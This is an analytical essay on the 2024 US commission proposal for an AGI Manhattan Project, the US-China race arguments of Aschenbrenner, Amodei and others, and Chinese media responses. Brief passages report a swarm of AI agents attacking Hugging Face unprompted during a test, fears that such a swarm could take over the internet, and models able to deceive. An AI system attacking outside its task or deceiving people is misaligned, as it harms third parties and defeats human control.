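# Chinese readings of American proposals for an AGI Manhattan Project

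## What the US commission proposed in November 2024

On 19 November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that matches or exceeds human ability across all cognitive tasks. Essays from Silicon Valley had made a similar case earlier that year, arguing that the United States must reach AGI, or the superintelligence that might follow it, before China does. At the same time, prominent people in the American AI industry were warning publicly that advanced AI could cause catastrophe through misuse or because humans lose control of it.

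Some Chinese commentators, state media and scholars read American proposals to race for AGI together with American warnings about its dangers. They argued that if Americans want to be first, their warnings must serve to keep everyone else behind. Other Chinese readers drew different conclusions from the same proposals. Whether the suspicious reading is right depends partly on what the commission proposed, why, and with what authority.

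### An advisory body

Congress created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) in October 2000 to study how trade with China affects American national security. According to USCC's *Fact Sheet*, it has twelve members, who serve two-year terms. The Senate majority and minority leaders, the Speaker of the House and the House minority leader each pick three, so each party fills half the seats. The Commission holds hearings, reports once a year and recommends laws. It cannot pass laws, launch programmes or give orders to government departments, and Congress can ignore its recommendations.

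Its advice does show where the two parties agree. All twelve members voted for USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), and they marked ten of its 32 recommendations as the most important. The AGI programme is listed first among the ten. The Commission did not say that the numbering was a ranking, though most readers took it for one. Robin Cleveland, the chairman, did not mention AGI when she presented the report. The technology policies she singled out in *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman* (2024) were export controls, import controls on communications technology, reviews of American investment abroad and coordination with partners.

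### The recommendation

The Commission recommended that Congress set up and pay for a programme on the model of the Manhattan Project, with the aim of "racing to and acquiring" an AGI capability, and named two steps towards it.

Under one part of the proposal, Congress would give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the funds to pay for them. American agencies mostly rely on yearly appropriations, and a company will hesitate to build a data centre for a customer whose budget may be gone next autumn. A multiyear contract would reduce that risk. The state would set the goal and pay private firms to do the building.

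The other step would have used the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, a set of rules that lets the US government move its defence orders to the front of a supplier's queue. A supplier must fill orders rated DO before ordinary commercial ones, and orders rated DX before either. The Commission wanted the secretary of defense to give the DX rating to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". A maker of chips or electrical transformers might then have had to serve the AGI programme ahead of its other customers. The Commission did not specify which items would qualify.

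The recommendation also doesn't specify a budget, a lead agency, a date, or who would control an AGI once someone had built it. Martina and Tong (2024) noted in their Reuters report, *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative*, that the Commission stressed partnerships between government and industry but offered no specific investment strategies.

The historical comparison partly fills in what the text leaves open. The Manhattan Project was the wartime programme, under the command of the US Army, that built the first atomic bombs. It worked in secret at closed sites such as Los Alamos in New Mexico, and the scientists who had urged the government to start it feared that Germany would get the bomb first. *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) compares it with the Apollo programme, which put people on the Moon.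 Each cost about 0.4 per cent of American GDP a year, the equivalent of some $100 billion today. Apollo was public and civilian, and its technology spread into many uses, whereas the Manhattan Project was classified, military-led and devoted to a single product. If the Commission had only wanted to convey scale, it could have cited Apollo instead. The name "Manhattan Project" also suggests secrecy, state direction and a rival who may get there first, although the recommendation does not mention secrecy.

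Matt Chessen, a former US diplomat, and Craig Martell, who was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, criticised the proposal from inside the American security establishment. They thought the Manhattan Project framing could set off a militarised race with China. The United States might lose that race, they thought, because it would depend on power stations and data centres, and China builds large infrastructure fast. They also expected a secret programme to damage public trust in AI, as the association with weapons had damaged trust in nuclear power. But they called American leadership in AGI vital, and disagreed with the Commission about how to pursue it.

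### The evidence that China was racing

Jacob Helberg, one of the twelve commissioners, argued for haste. He told Martina and Tong of Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" and that countries which first exploit a period of rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. Helberg was then a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells data software to armed forces and intelligence agencies. Such firms stand to gain from a national AI programme, which is a reason to check his claim but does not make it false.

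The journalist Garrison Lovely checked the report on the day of its release. In *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, published in his newsletter Obsolete, he reported that its 793 pages mention AGI only a handful of times, always in the passages that recommend the programme. Helberg did not answer his request for comment. The chapter behind the recommendation, USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, supports Lovely's finding. It surveys AI over some 25 pages, from chips to military robots, without discussing AGI, and its closing part on implications for the United States does not mention AGI either. Lovely's figure of 344 endnotes is wrong, since this chapter alone has more than 600, but the error does not affect his finding about AGI.

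The chapter does document a Chinese state that wants to lead in AI and spends heavily to get there. China's 2017 national plan set the aim of leadership in AI theory, technology and applications by 2030, and in May 2024 the government-backed chip fund raised another $47.5 billion. The Commission also described how far China had to go:

| Ingredient of AI | The Commission's assessment in 2024 |
|---|---|
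| Advanced chips | Chinese makers about five years behind in high-volume production of leading-edge logic chips |
| Cloud computing | Three US firms hold 67 per cent of the world market, China's three largest about 8 per cent |
| AI models | US ahead; industry estimates of the Chinese lag range from at least one year to at least two |
| Data | Advantages on both sides |

None of this amounts to a Chinese race to AGI. A government can want the world's leading AI industry without trying to build a machine that outperforms people at everything, and Lovely argued that the 2017 plan seems to aim only for industrial leadership. Its 2030 target is a core AI industry worth one trillion yuan, which he compared with ordinary market forecasts. The premier's 2024 "AI+" initiative, which the Commission's own chapter describes, likewise aims to use digital technology in the existing economy.

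Lovely also criticised the Commission's definition of AGI, which describes it both as "as good as" human ability and as surpassing the sharpest minds at every task. This makes it unclear when the programme would have reached its goal. He found muddled passages on the technology, including one that calls OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, a "closed model". These errors suggest that the drafters did not know the subject well, but they have no bearing on what China was doing.

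Lovely did not claim that China was not racing, only that the report gave no evidence that it was. The Commission had received classified briefings and puts some of what it learns into a classified annex, so its members may have known more than they published. The public case, which was all that anyone else in Washington or Beijing could see, rested on one commissioner's word.

There was some weak testimony on the other side. In a comment on Lovely's article, the pseudonymous AI writer Gwern relayed what the physicist Steve Hsu had reported after talking to investors, researchers and people in government in China in 2024. By Hsu's account, China had no Manhattan Project of its own and did not want one. It would let the Americans go first, catch up within a few years and win on cost. This is third-hand, and conditions may have changed since. It is slightly more credible because Hsu had long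 predicted that China would overtake the West in science, so he was not in the habit of playing down Chinese strength. Gwern also used the history of the original Manhattan Project to argue against a race. The project continued after it had become obvious that neither Germany nor Japan had a serious rival programme, and its success made other countries, above all the Soviet Union, want their own bomb. He asked what the United States would do with a lead of a year or two, and found no answer among those who wanted the race.

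### Safety as a reason

In the chapter, the Commission gave economic and military reasons for its recommendation: whoever leads in key technologies will reap the profits and tip the balance of power. It did not argue that the United States must build AGI first to keep it safe, and the recommendation does not contain the word "safety".

The chapter discusses AI safety only in a text box about diplomacy. There the Commission listed China's attendance at the British AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi that month to hold talks on AI risk, China's support for a UN resolution in March 2024, and a closed meeting of officials in Geneva in May. It judged this engagement to be "surface-level" because China would not commit to limits on military AI. The Commission thus treated safety as a test of Chinese good faith, and did not warn there that its own proposed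 programme might be dangerous.

### What became of the proposal

Congress does not appear to have passed a law creating the programme. In April 2025, Chessen and Martell still wrote about a national AGI project as a possibility, and conceded that it could seem unrealistic while the Trump administration was shrinking the federal government.

Other initiatives followed instead, and foreign readers have sometimes mistaken them for the proposed project. At the White House in January 2025, President Trump presented Stargate, a venture of OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank, the software company Oracle and the Emirati fund MGX. The partners said they intended to invest up to $500 billion in American data centres over four years. That is spending on the scale of a Manhattan Project, but investors were to provide the money, and the companies would own the result. The administration's AI Action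 Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, sets out measures to loosen regulation, speed up the construction of data centres and power supply, and sell American AI to allies. It leaves the building of advanced models to companies.

The Genesis Mission comes closest to the Commission's language. In an executive order of November 2025, Trump instructed the Department of Energy, whose laboratories partly grew out of the Manhattan Project, to combine government supercomputers and scientific data into one platform for research with AI. The order compares the effort with the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, but its declared purpose is faster scientific discovery, and it does not set AGI as the goal. By then Trump himself was using the language of a race and of the Manhattan Project, which matters more than an advisory body using it, but nobody had set up the crash programme that the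 Commission asked for.

The Commission's own priorities also shifted. A new federal body for economic statecraft topped its 2025 list, according to ANI's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. Economic statecraft means using instruments such as sanctions and export controls, which here are the US rules that restrict sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. The 2026 report came out on 18 November with 30 recommendations, ten of them key ones, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), whose headline mentions AI, chips and data security. *美國會報告：中國結合多重手段 加大對台施壓* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site UDN, picked out proposals to protect sensitive data, strengthen semiconductor production and help Taiwan withstand Chinese pressure. UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026), which summarises a CNBC report,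 gives the Commission's view that China still trails well behind in computing power, primarily because of the export controls. Neither UDN nor UA.News mentions an AGI programme, but short press accounts leave out most of the 30 recommendations.

### Aim, pretext and effect

Chinese critics of American AI policy make several claims, often in the same breath, and each needs evidence of its own.

The aim claim is that the United States seeks to stay ahead of China in AI. Readers make this claim when they quote the words "racing to and acquiring" and conclude that Washington wants to be first. The claim is hard to dispute in the Commission's case. Its twelve members wanted to speed up their own country and slow down China, and they included both aims in the same list of ten key recommendations in 2024. In the fourth, they asked for a task force to work on "limiting China's access to and development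 of advanced technologies" that endanger American security.

The pretext claim is that Americans warn about the risks of AI in order to keep that lead. An example would be a columnist writing that the head of an American laboratory talks of AI escaping human control so that other countries will stop building it. Such a motive is hard to infer from a policy document.

The effect claim is that measures Americans propose in the name of safety would preserve the American lead, whatever their proponents intend. For example, if all countries agreed to train no AI system more powerful than today's best, the leading country would keep its lead, even if everyone who signed was sincerely worried about safety. Evidence about motives doesn't affect this claim, because it is about who gains and who loses.

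The Commission's recommendation is strong evidence for the aim claim. It cannot establish pretext by itself, because it contains no risk warning that might be insincere. To argue pretext, a critic has to show that warnings from other Americans serve the Commission's purpose. The recommendation provides almost no evidence about effect, since it was a plan to accelerate AGI development and restrained nobody.

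### Whom the Chinese voices speak for

The Chinese authors vary in standing as much as the American ones do. Only the government can state its own position, and on foreign affairs it does so mainly through Foreign Ministry spokespeople, who answer questions from the press. Their answers commit Beijing in a way that no article does, but they tend to be brief and general, so they rarely make clear what officials think of a particular American essay or report.

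The Communist Party owns both the *People's Daily* and the *Global Times*. The *People's Daily* is the organ of the party's Central Committee. The *Global Times*, from the same publishing house, is a nationalist tabloid that carried an article about the Commission's proposal in December 2024. An unsigned editorial in the *People's Daily* is close to an official statement. A signed opinion piece in the *Global Times* carries much less authority. It shows what the party is willing to see in print, and the writer is often an academic with independent views.

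Several ministries have think tanks. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations have ties to the Ministry of State Security, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology works under the industry ministry. Researchers there write for officials as well as the public, so their work is a better guide to what ministries are reading than to what they have decided. University scholars publish under their own names and disagree with one another, and some also advise the government. But they work under censorship, so if none of them openly contradicts the leadership, that doesn't mean they all agree with it.

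Commercial technology media depend on readers and advertising, and are also subject to censorship. They translate American news quickly and tend to use dramatic headlines. They are useful evidence of what Chinese engineers and investors read about American AI.

In August 2026, the Shanghai news site Guancha (观察者网), which is commercial but strongly nationalist, published *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷：中国占尽优势，咱也得搞* (2026). The article calls the Commission a China-hawk body and accuses it of hyping a report on Chinese data policy. It says that Michael Kuiken, the Commission's vice-chairman, led a delegation to China in late July, the first in seven years, and complained of a cold reception and of meetings that never took place. It also quotes Denis Simon, an American scholar of Chinese technology, who says the Chinese see the Commission as a participant in making policy, not a neutral fact-finder. His explanation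 is plausible, given what the Commission recommends, but no Chinese official in the article makes the same point.

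## The American argument that safety depends on staying ahead

The Commission gave no safety reason for racing, but others already had. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI on ways to control AI systems smarter than people, published a book-length essay, *Situational Awareness*. He argued that rushing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would be extremely dangerous, and that the United States could avoid rushing only if it was well ahead of China. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has made his own version of the argument since October 2024, and in September 2026 he combined it with a call to slow down.

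### From short timelines to a government project

Aschenbrenner began by forecasting that by 2027 AI would be able to do any job a person can do remotely, including AI research. The computing power used to train the best models had been growing about threefold a year, and better algorithms had added about as much again, for a combined gain of roughly tenfold a year. In his comparison, such gains had taken OpenAI's models from the level of a preschool child in 2019 to that of a bright high-school student in 2023, and he expected another jump of that size over the next four years. The *Summary of Situational Awareness* on the Effective Altruism Forum gives his estimate that vastly superhuman systems would follow about a year later.

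That extra year matters a great deal to the argument about China. If AI improves that fast once it does its own research, a country with a lead of a few months could have systems far cleverer than people while its rival's systems are only about as clever as people.

Kannegieter (2024), writing in Lawfare two months after the essay appeared, objected that its forecast rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach later compared the predictions with events and found those about computing and energy more convincing than those about political coalitions. If AGI is decades away, the argument is still coherent, but a crash programme is unnecessary.

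Aschenbrenner extended the argument to war in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. In the Gulf War, an American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31 of its own. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give a comparable advantage, because billions of automated researchers would compress decades of weapons development into a few years. He thought the leader could probably find and destroy even a rival's nuclear submarines and mobile missiles. If he is right about this, no great power can safely come second.

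He did not think China was close in mid-2024, or trying especially hard. Its models were at best equal to those of second-tier American labs. But he expected the Communist Party to "wake up" to AGI, and then to have a clear path to catching up. China could already make seven-nanometre chips, which he considered good enough. In ten years it had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. American labs guarded their algorithms so badly that Chinese spies could steal whatever China still lacked. He therefore put more weight on securing the labs than on any other measure.

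Security was also one of his reasons for expecting a government project by 2027 or 2028. He wrote that no start-up could handle superintelligence. He pictured the leading AI companies working for the state much like defence contractors, with the most sensitive research in secure government facilities. This was partly a prediction and partly a recommendation, since he thought it reckless to leave a decisive weapon to a private firm and its chief executive. The Commission's proposal five months later went less far, because it left open who would have control.

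Aschenbrenner argues that safety depends on having a large lead. During the rapid advance from AGI to superintelligence, developers would face new technical problems in ensuring they could trust and control their systems. They might have to pause for six months, or give a large share of their computing power to alignment research, which is work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. A country two years ahead would have time to do this, but one only two months ahead would have "no margin at all for safety" and would almost certainly keep racing for fear of what its rival was about to do.

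Aschenbrenner called the hope for a treaty "fanciful". He argued that two governments that took AGI seriously enough to fear it would also see what they could gain by having it first. Under the arms control of the 1980s, each superpower kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. He thought an agreement to hold back from superintelligence would be more like disarmament to zero, where whoever cheats first dominates everyone else. He therefore proposed that America wait until it was clear that it would win the race, then offer China noninterference in its affairs and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology.

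### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) is mostly about the good that "powerful AI" could do. By this he means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can use every tool available to a person working at a computer. Towards the end he turns to politics, where his main concern at this stage is who would hold power. He sees no strong reason to expect that AI would favour democracy by itself, and proposes that a coalition of democracies secure its own chip supply, build quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment. The coalition would use military superiority to deter its enemies and offer everyone else the benefits of AI. He expects that as more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would find it better to accept the same bargain than to keep competing.

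In January 2025, Amodei (2025) and the former White House official Matt Pottinger wrote in the Wall Street Journal that the incoming Trump administration could "establish a historic advantage for the U.S. and the free world". Later that month, the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to the best American models at lower cost. In an essay on the news, Amodei wrote that the purpose of export controls was "keeping democratic nations at the forefront of AI development". He added that a temporary lead might become a lasting one because AI systems can help build better ones. He told ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, that three to five American companies and one Chinese company could now make models at or near the frontier, but that the Chinese company would keep up only if it got enough chips.

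Safety became more prominent in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), a 19,000-word essay on how powerful AI could go wrong. As Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes* summarised it, democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies, yet carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. Amodei argued that export controls make both possible, because denying autocracies the chips gives democracies a buffer of a few years in which to build more carefully. This buffer depends on a shortage of advanced chips holding China back. Aschenbrenner had also called the chip controls "a huge deal", but he doubted that such a shortage would stop China.

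In June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei complained that political institutions moved far too slowly for AI. By September he wanted AI development to slow down, and he gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own over many steps, had attacked the company Hugging Face during a test, although nobody had asked them to. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

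Amodei also said he had not wanted a pause in 2023 because nobody would have known what to do with the time. The models of that period were too weak to show the dangers that researchers needed to study, and he compared working with them to investigating human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 could deceive and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could learn from them, and an extra year or two of work might greatly reduce the risk. Aschenbrenner had assumed that time would be useful when it came, but Amodei claimed that it had become useful only recently.

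His plan had three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law stood in the way. Third, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, above all China's. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four levels of this coordination, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons up to a full pause.

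In the same essay, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei backed several measures against China: restrictions on advanced chips and chip-making equipment, stronger protection against the theft of models, and action against unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. He wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world", as quoted in KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). He believed the measures, if done well, would slow China enough "to widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". Chinese critics focused on that sentence. The Global Times quoted it in an article that the Russian state outlet Sputnik republished as *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’*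 (2026).

Amodei (2026) still held that safety depends on staying ahead in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November. He proposed American laws that would include limits on how fast AI may improve itself, but he still thought a halt undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also still wanted Washington to coordinate with Beijing on safety while keeping the export controls.

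His company makes the same case under its own name. Tarun Chhabra, who handles national security policy at Anthropic, complained to a Senate committee that the Biden administration had not acted fast or decisively enough to "maintain and extend America's lead in AI". He called access to advanced chips and the tools for making them the most significant factor within American control that could let China close the gap (Chhabra 2025). Anthropic's paper on two scenarios for 2028 begins by stating that democracies must lead in developing and deploying AI. Aschenbrenner, Amodei and Anthropic have all stated this aim openly, so it does not have to be inferred. They gave two reasons for it: an authoritarian government should not hold such power, and a country in a close race will not take the time to be careful.

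### What a lead can buy

The second reason is that a longer lead gives America more time for safety work. Suppose America would reach superintelligence twelve months before China if both went at full speed. It could stop for six months to study whether its systems are safe and still finish six months ahead. With a two-month lead, the same stop would leave it four months behind. The American programme's leaders would then have to choose between skipping most of the safety work and letting China win. China can see this, so it would have no reason to be careful either.

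So a developer stays first as long as the delay for safety is shorter than the lead. This puts the two reasons for wanting a lead in conflict. A government that worries about authoritarian power wants to keep every month of its lead, while one that worries about losing control of AI has to give some months up. A government with both worries must decide how many to give up, and that can't be determined from Aschenbrenner's two years or Amodei's "year or two". David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI adviser, put America "only six to nine months ahead of China", as 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* reports, and concluded that "every month counts". He wanted to use the lead to stay in front and thought none of it could be spared for caution.

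A country's lead is also different from a company's. An American lab might be half a year ahead of DeepSeek but only three weeks ahead of its nearest competitor in San Francisco. If it stopped alone for six months, that competitor would overtake it long before DeepSeek caught up. The American lead can provide time for safety work only if something makes all the American labs slow down together. Aschenbrenner's government project is meant to do this, as is Amodei's agreement among companies in democratic countries. Without either, chip controls would give American firms more time, but they might use it to race each other.

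80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice and runs a podcast on AI risk, put America's lead over China at about six and a half months in late 2026, based on scores on dozens of AI tests. That is far short of Aschenbrenner's two years, and just enough for the six-month stop he had in mind. The gap in computing power is much wider. 80,000 Hours estimates that America has roughly 16 times as much as China, while Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts it at about ten times.

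The gap in models is smaller than the gap in computing power partly because Chinese labs learn from American ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares them to a cyclist sheltered from the wind by the leader. Chinese labs train on the outputs of American models, copy proven methods, and pick up leaked ideas. By the newsletter's estimate, they are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help. If American labs hold finished models back for an extra six months of testing, Chinese labs also wait about six months longer for new models to learn from, so the real gap may hardly change. Limiting American labs' computing power would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it.

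These are estimates about a situation that has not yet happened, and holding back a finished model is a smaller step than Amodei asks for, because the labs would keep building more powerful ones. Still, the estimates weaken the usual objection that any American slowdown would let China win the race. They also weaken the case for racing, because if a modest lead allows more caution than people assume, America can already exercise some caution without first running a crash programme.

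### When the rival speeds up

In the calculations so far, China's pace is either fixed or slowed by American caution. A declared race could instead speed China up. A government whose main rival announces a programme to win a "decisive" military advantage will probably try harder itself, shrinking the lead before anyone can use it to work on safety. The months in the table are invented to show how much this matters.

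| American lead at the start | Months spent on safety | Months China gains by speeding up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 | 0 | America first by 6 months |
| 12 | 6 | 4 | America first by 2 months |
| 12 | 6 | 8 | China first by 2 months |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | China first by 4 months |

*Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this point against *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner wrote as if the race were coming anyway. The reply argues that his description helps cause the race by presenting a danger to everyone as a contest between nations, in which extraordinary measures and military force seem natural. It draws on the political scientist Nathan Sears, who argued that states failed to deal with the great threats of the 20th century because they repeatedly thought in terms of national security rather than humanity as a whole. Chessen and Martell had the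 same worry about the Commission's proposal.

Aschenbrenner could answer that China would recognize the importance of AGI in any case. Once AI companies are worth trillions of dollars and AI systems do the work of programmers, any intelligence service would notice without reading an American report. The United States would then lose a few months at most by announcing its project. That is a fair reply, but in making it he would concede that the Chinese effort he feared had not begun in 2024, and the Commission did not show that it had.

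Amodei can instead answer that a government that wants to speed up still needs chips. Export controls may both alarm Beijing and keep it from acting on that alarm. This works as long as China cannot make enough good chips of its own, and the controls give it a strong incentive to learn how. Aschenbrenner cannot use this answer as easily, since he thought that seven-nanometre chips would be good enough and that electricity, where China is strong, would be the real bottleneck.

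The New Indian Express article describes a formal model of such a race, in a preprint from the Belgian university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology. Two players decide whether to race or pause. Their choices depend on the gap between them, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of AI, and how sure they are that the prize exists. Both may pause, both may race, or both may want to pause but fear that the other will cheat. In the fourth case, which the article applies to Amodei's essay, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. In the model, the laggard stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, and cutting its chip supply does not have that effect. By the article's count, Amodei gave three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing data on AI incidents with Beijing.

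A model with two players and four parameters can't settle what China would do. Chip controls might still slow the sprint, even if they don't remove the desire to sprint. But the model shows a difficulty in Amodei's plan, which needs China both to cooperate on pacing and to accept falling further behind. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing will never sign a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He proposes that Washington threaten to throttle China's AI development, and give up the throttling in exchange for a deal under which both sides slow down. Aschenbrenner had seen the same difficulty and concluded, more harshly, that China would negotiate only after it had plainly lost.

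### Americans who reject the race

Besides speeding up or giving in, China could sabotage an American project. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, described how a state might do this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025). If a rival were close to a monopoly on superintelligence, the state might begin with spies and hidden cyberattacks that spoil the training of a model, then attack power stations or bomb data centres. The three called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and thought it already discouraged countries from seeking dominance. An American Manhattan Project would depend on China not interfering, and its enormous data centres would be visible to satellites.

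All three cared about American strength. They wanted more chip factories in the United States, close tracking of where advanced chips go, and strict protection of powerful models against theft. Two months earlier, Wang had bought a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell Trump that America must win the "AI war". All three rejected an attempt at monopoly because they thought it would end in conflict.

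Aschenbrenner also saw this danger. He expected strong incentives for a first strike while the leader was pulling away, and he wanted to offer China its deal partly to avoid a last-ditch attack. But he believed that America could get through this period if its lead was large enough. On the sabotage view, a larger lead makes the period more dangerous because it gives the rival a stronger reason to strike. Deterrence by sabotage also has a serious weakness, because it depends on each side knowing how close the other is. The New Indian Express points out that, from outside, a data centre training its own successor looks just like one answering questions about recipes. A government that guesses wrong could act too late or start an unnecessary war.

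Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and the president of the Future of Life Institute, answered the Commission in November 2024, calling an AGI race a "suicide race". He argued that a system better than people at general problem-solving would also be better at AI research, and could therefore improve itself faster than anyone could follow. Since researchers don't know how to control such a system, he reasoned, the first country to build it would lose control of it. He had made the same objection to Amodei's coalition of democracies a month earlier. He recommended that America lead the world in building what he calls tool AI, meaning systems for particular purposes, such as medicine or defence, that stay under human control.

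If Tegmark is right, the military advantage that motivates the argument does not exist, because it would belong to the machine rather than its owner. Bauschard (2026) raises a similar question about Amodei's September essay in *The Race to What?*. He agrees that America cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks why we should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh industry, energy, alliances and every other source of national strength. Supporters of the lead can reply that they want the extra time to solve the control problem, in which case the dispute is about how much time that takes.

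Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimates that making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead (*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, 2026). In the terms of the worked example, the delay exceeds the lead whatever Washington does about chips. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show Beijing that America is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as America could without losing, and look for ways to slow China down.

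## How Chinese commentators responded to the commission's proposal

Six weeks after the Commission reported, the Chinese newspaper Global Times published a commentary on the proposal, *US Manhattan Project-style AI plan exposes its urge to maintain tech dominance* (2024). The text is much milder than its accusing headline. The newspaper did not name the author, whom it described as an expert at the China Center for Information Industry Development, a think tank belonging to the industry ministry.

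The author began with President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, which American media expected the incoming Trump administration to repeal. The author explained the repeal as a way to speed up research in Silicon Valley and keep the American edge over China. On this view, safety rules were holding American companies back. That fits badly with the idea that Washington promotes AI safety in order to stay ahead, although a suspicious reader could reply that Americans might want strict rules for other countries and loose ones for themselves.

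The author wrote that the programme's first objective was to "maintain the US' technological dominance on the global stage" and its second was economic growth. The author treated AGI as an industrial technology that would automate production, help people make decisions, and boost related businesses such as cloud computing. The article used a Reuters description that presented even the original Manhattan Project mainly as a large collaboration between government and the private sector. It did not discuss superintelligence, a decisive military advantage or loss of human control. It also left out the defence-priority rating that the Commission wanted, and Chessen and Martell's worries about secrecy and a militarised race.

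The last third of the article is about what other countries could learn from the plan. The author thought its prospects unclear but found that it "offers valuable insights". The author recommended that governments make technological innovation a strategic priority, plan for the long term with private companies, and concentrate people, materials and money on the hardest problems, as the United States did in the 1940s. This last lesson is very close to an official Chinese slogan, 集中力量办大事 ("concentrate strength to accomplish big things"), which the Communist Party uses to describe an advantage of its own system. A Chinese reader could take some satisfaction in seeing a US commission recommend the same method.

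The author made the claim about aims and had decent evidence for it. The article overstates American progress, though, by saying that the United States had already made AI a cornerstone of national strategy "through this initiative", when an advisory body had only proposed the initiative. The author did not claim that American warnings about AI catastrophe were a pretext, and the article never mentions those warnings. People who cite it as a Chinese accusation of bad faith over AI safety have probably read only the headline.

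### Silence at the Foreign Ministry

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs held a press conference on 20 November 2024, the day after the Commission reported, but the transcript mentions neither the Commission nor AGI (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on November 20, 2024*). Lin took questions about data flows, Thailand, Taiwan, Brazil, Russia's nuclear doctrine and a trial in Hong Kong. Reuters, whose reporters Martina and Tong had covered the proposal the day before, asked about a Pakistani military offensive.

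The ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on November 22, 2024* and *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on November 25, 2024* also don't mention the subject. The ministry could have commented on another day, or the comment could have come from the embassy in Washington, which often answers American reporters directly.

Nobody asked about the proposal at these briefings, so the silence there is weak evidence of indifference. But Chinese state media also attend and can raise subjects themselves. On 22 November the Global Times asked about new American visa restrictions on Hong Kong officials, and Lin threatened countermeasures. No state outlet asked him about the AGI programme. The most likely reason is that the Commission can only advise, while the visa restrictions came from the State Department.

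The ministry was much sharper about a measure that would hurt Chinese companies. On 25 November, Reuters asked about export restrictions that the Biden administration was expected to announce within days. Mao Ning accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" and of "malicious attempts to block and suppress China". She was saying that Americans used national security as a pretext for holding China back. Her complaint was about export controls, though, and she did not mention warnings that AI might escape human control.

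### Stargate mistaken for the Manhattan Project

Chinese scholars paid more attention to Stargate, the private data-centre venture that President Trump presented in January 2025, than to the commission's proposal. Li Shushu and Yang Guoliang of the Chinese Academy of Sciences assessed Stargate for Chinese science-policy planners in *Challenge and Enlightenment of the US "Stargate Project"* (2025). Their article is part of a project on national planning that the science ministry commissioned.

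They wrote that Stargate was meant to speed up work on AGI and so consolidate America's 技术霸主地位, its "position as technological hegemon". Their English abstract uses a milder phrase, "its position as a technology leader". This is not exactly a mistranslation, since the Chinese word for "hegemon" can also describe a company that dominates a market, but a reader of the abstract alone will miss the accusation. They added that the project explicitly aims to stay ahead of China and limit Chinese influence in AI.

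Much of what the commentators describe does not fit Stargate, however. They knew that Oracle, OpenAI and SoftBank were funding it, yet they presented it as a government programme with powers that no private venture has. Several of those powers match the Commission's requests from two months earlier, which also included a ban on Chinese investors taking board seats in strategic technology sectors, according to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*.

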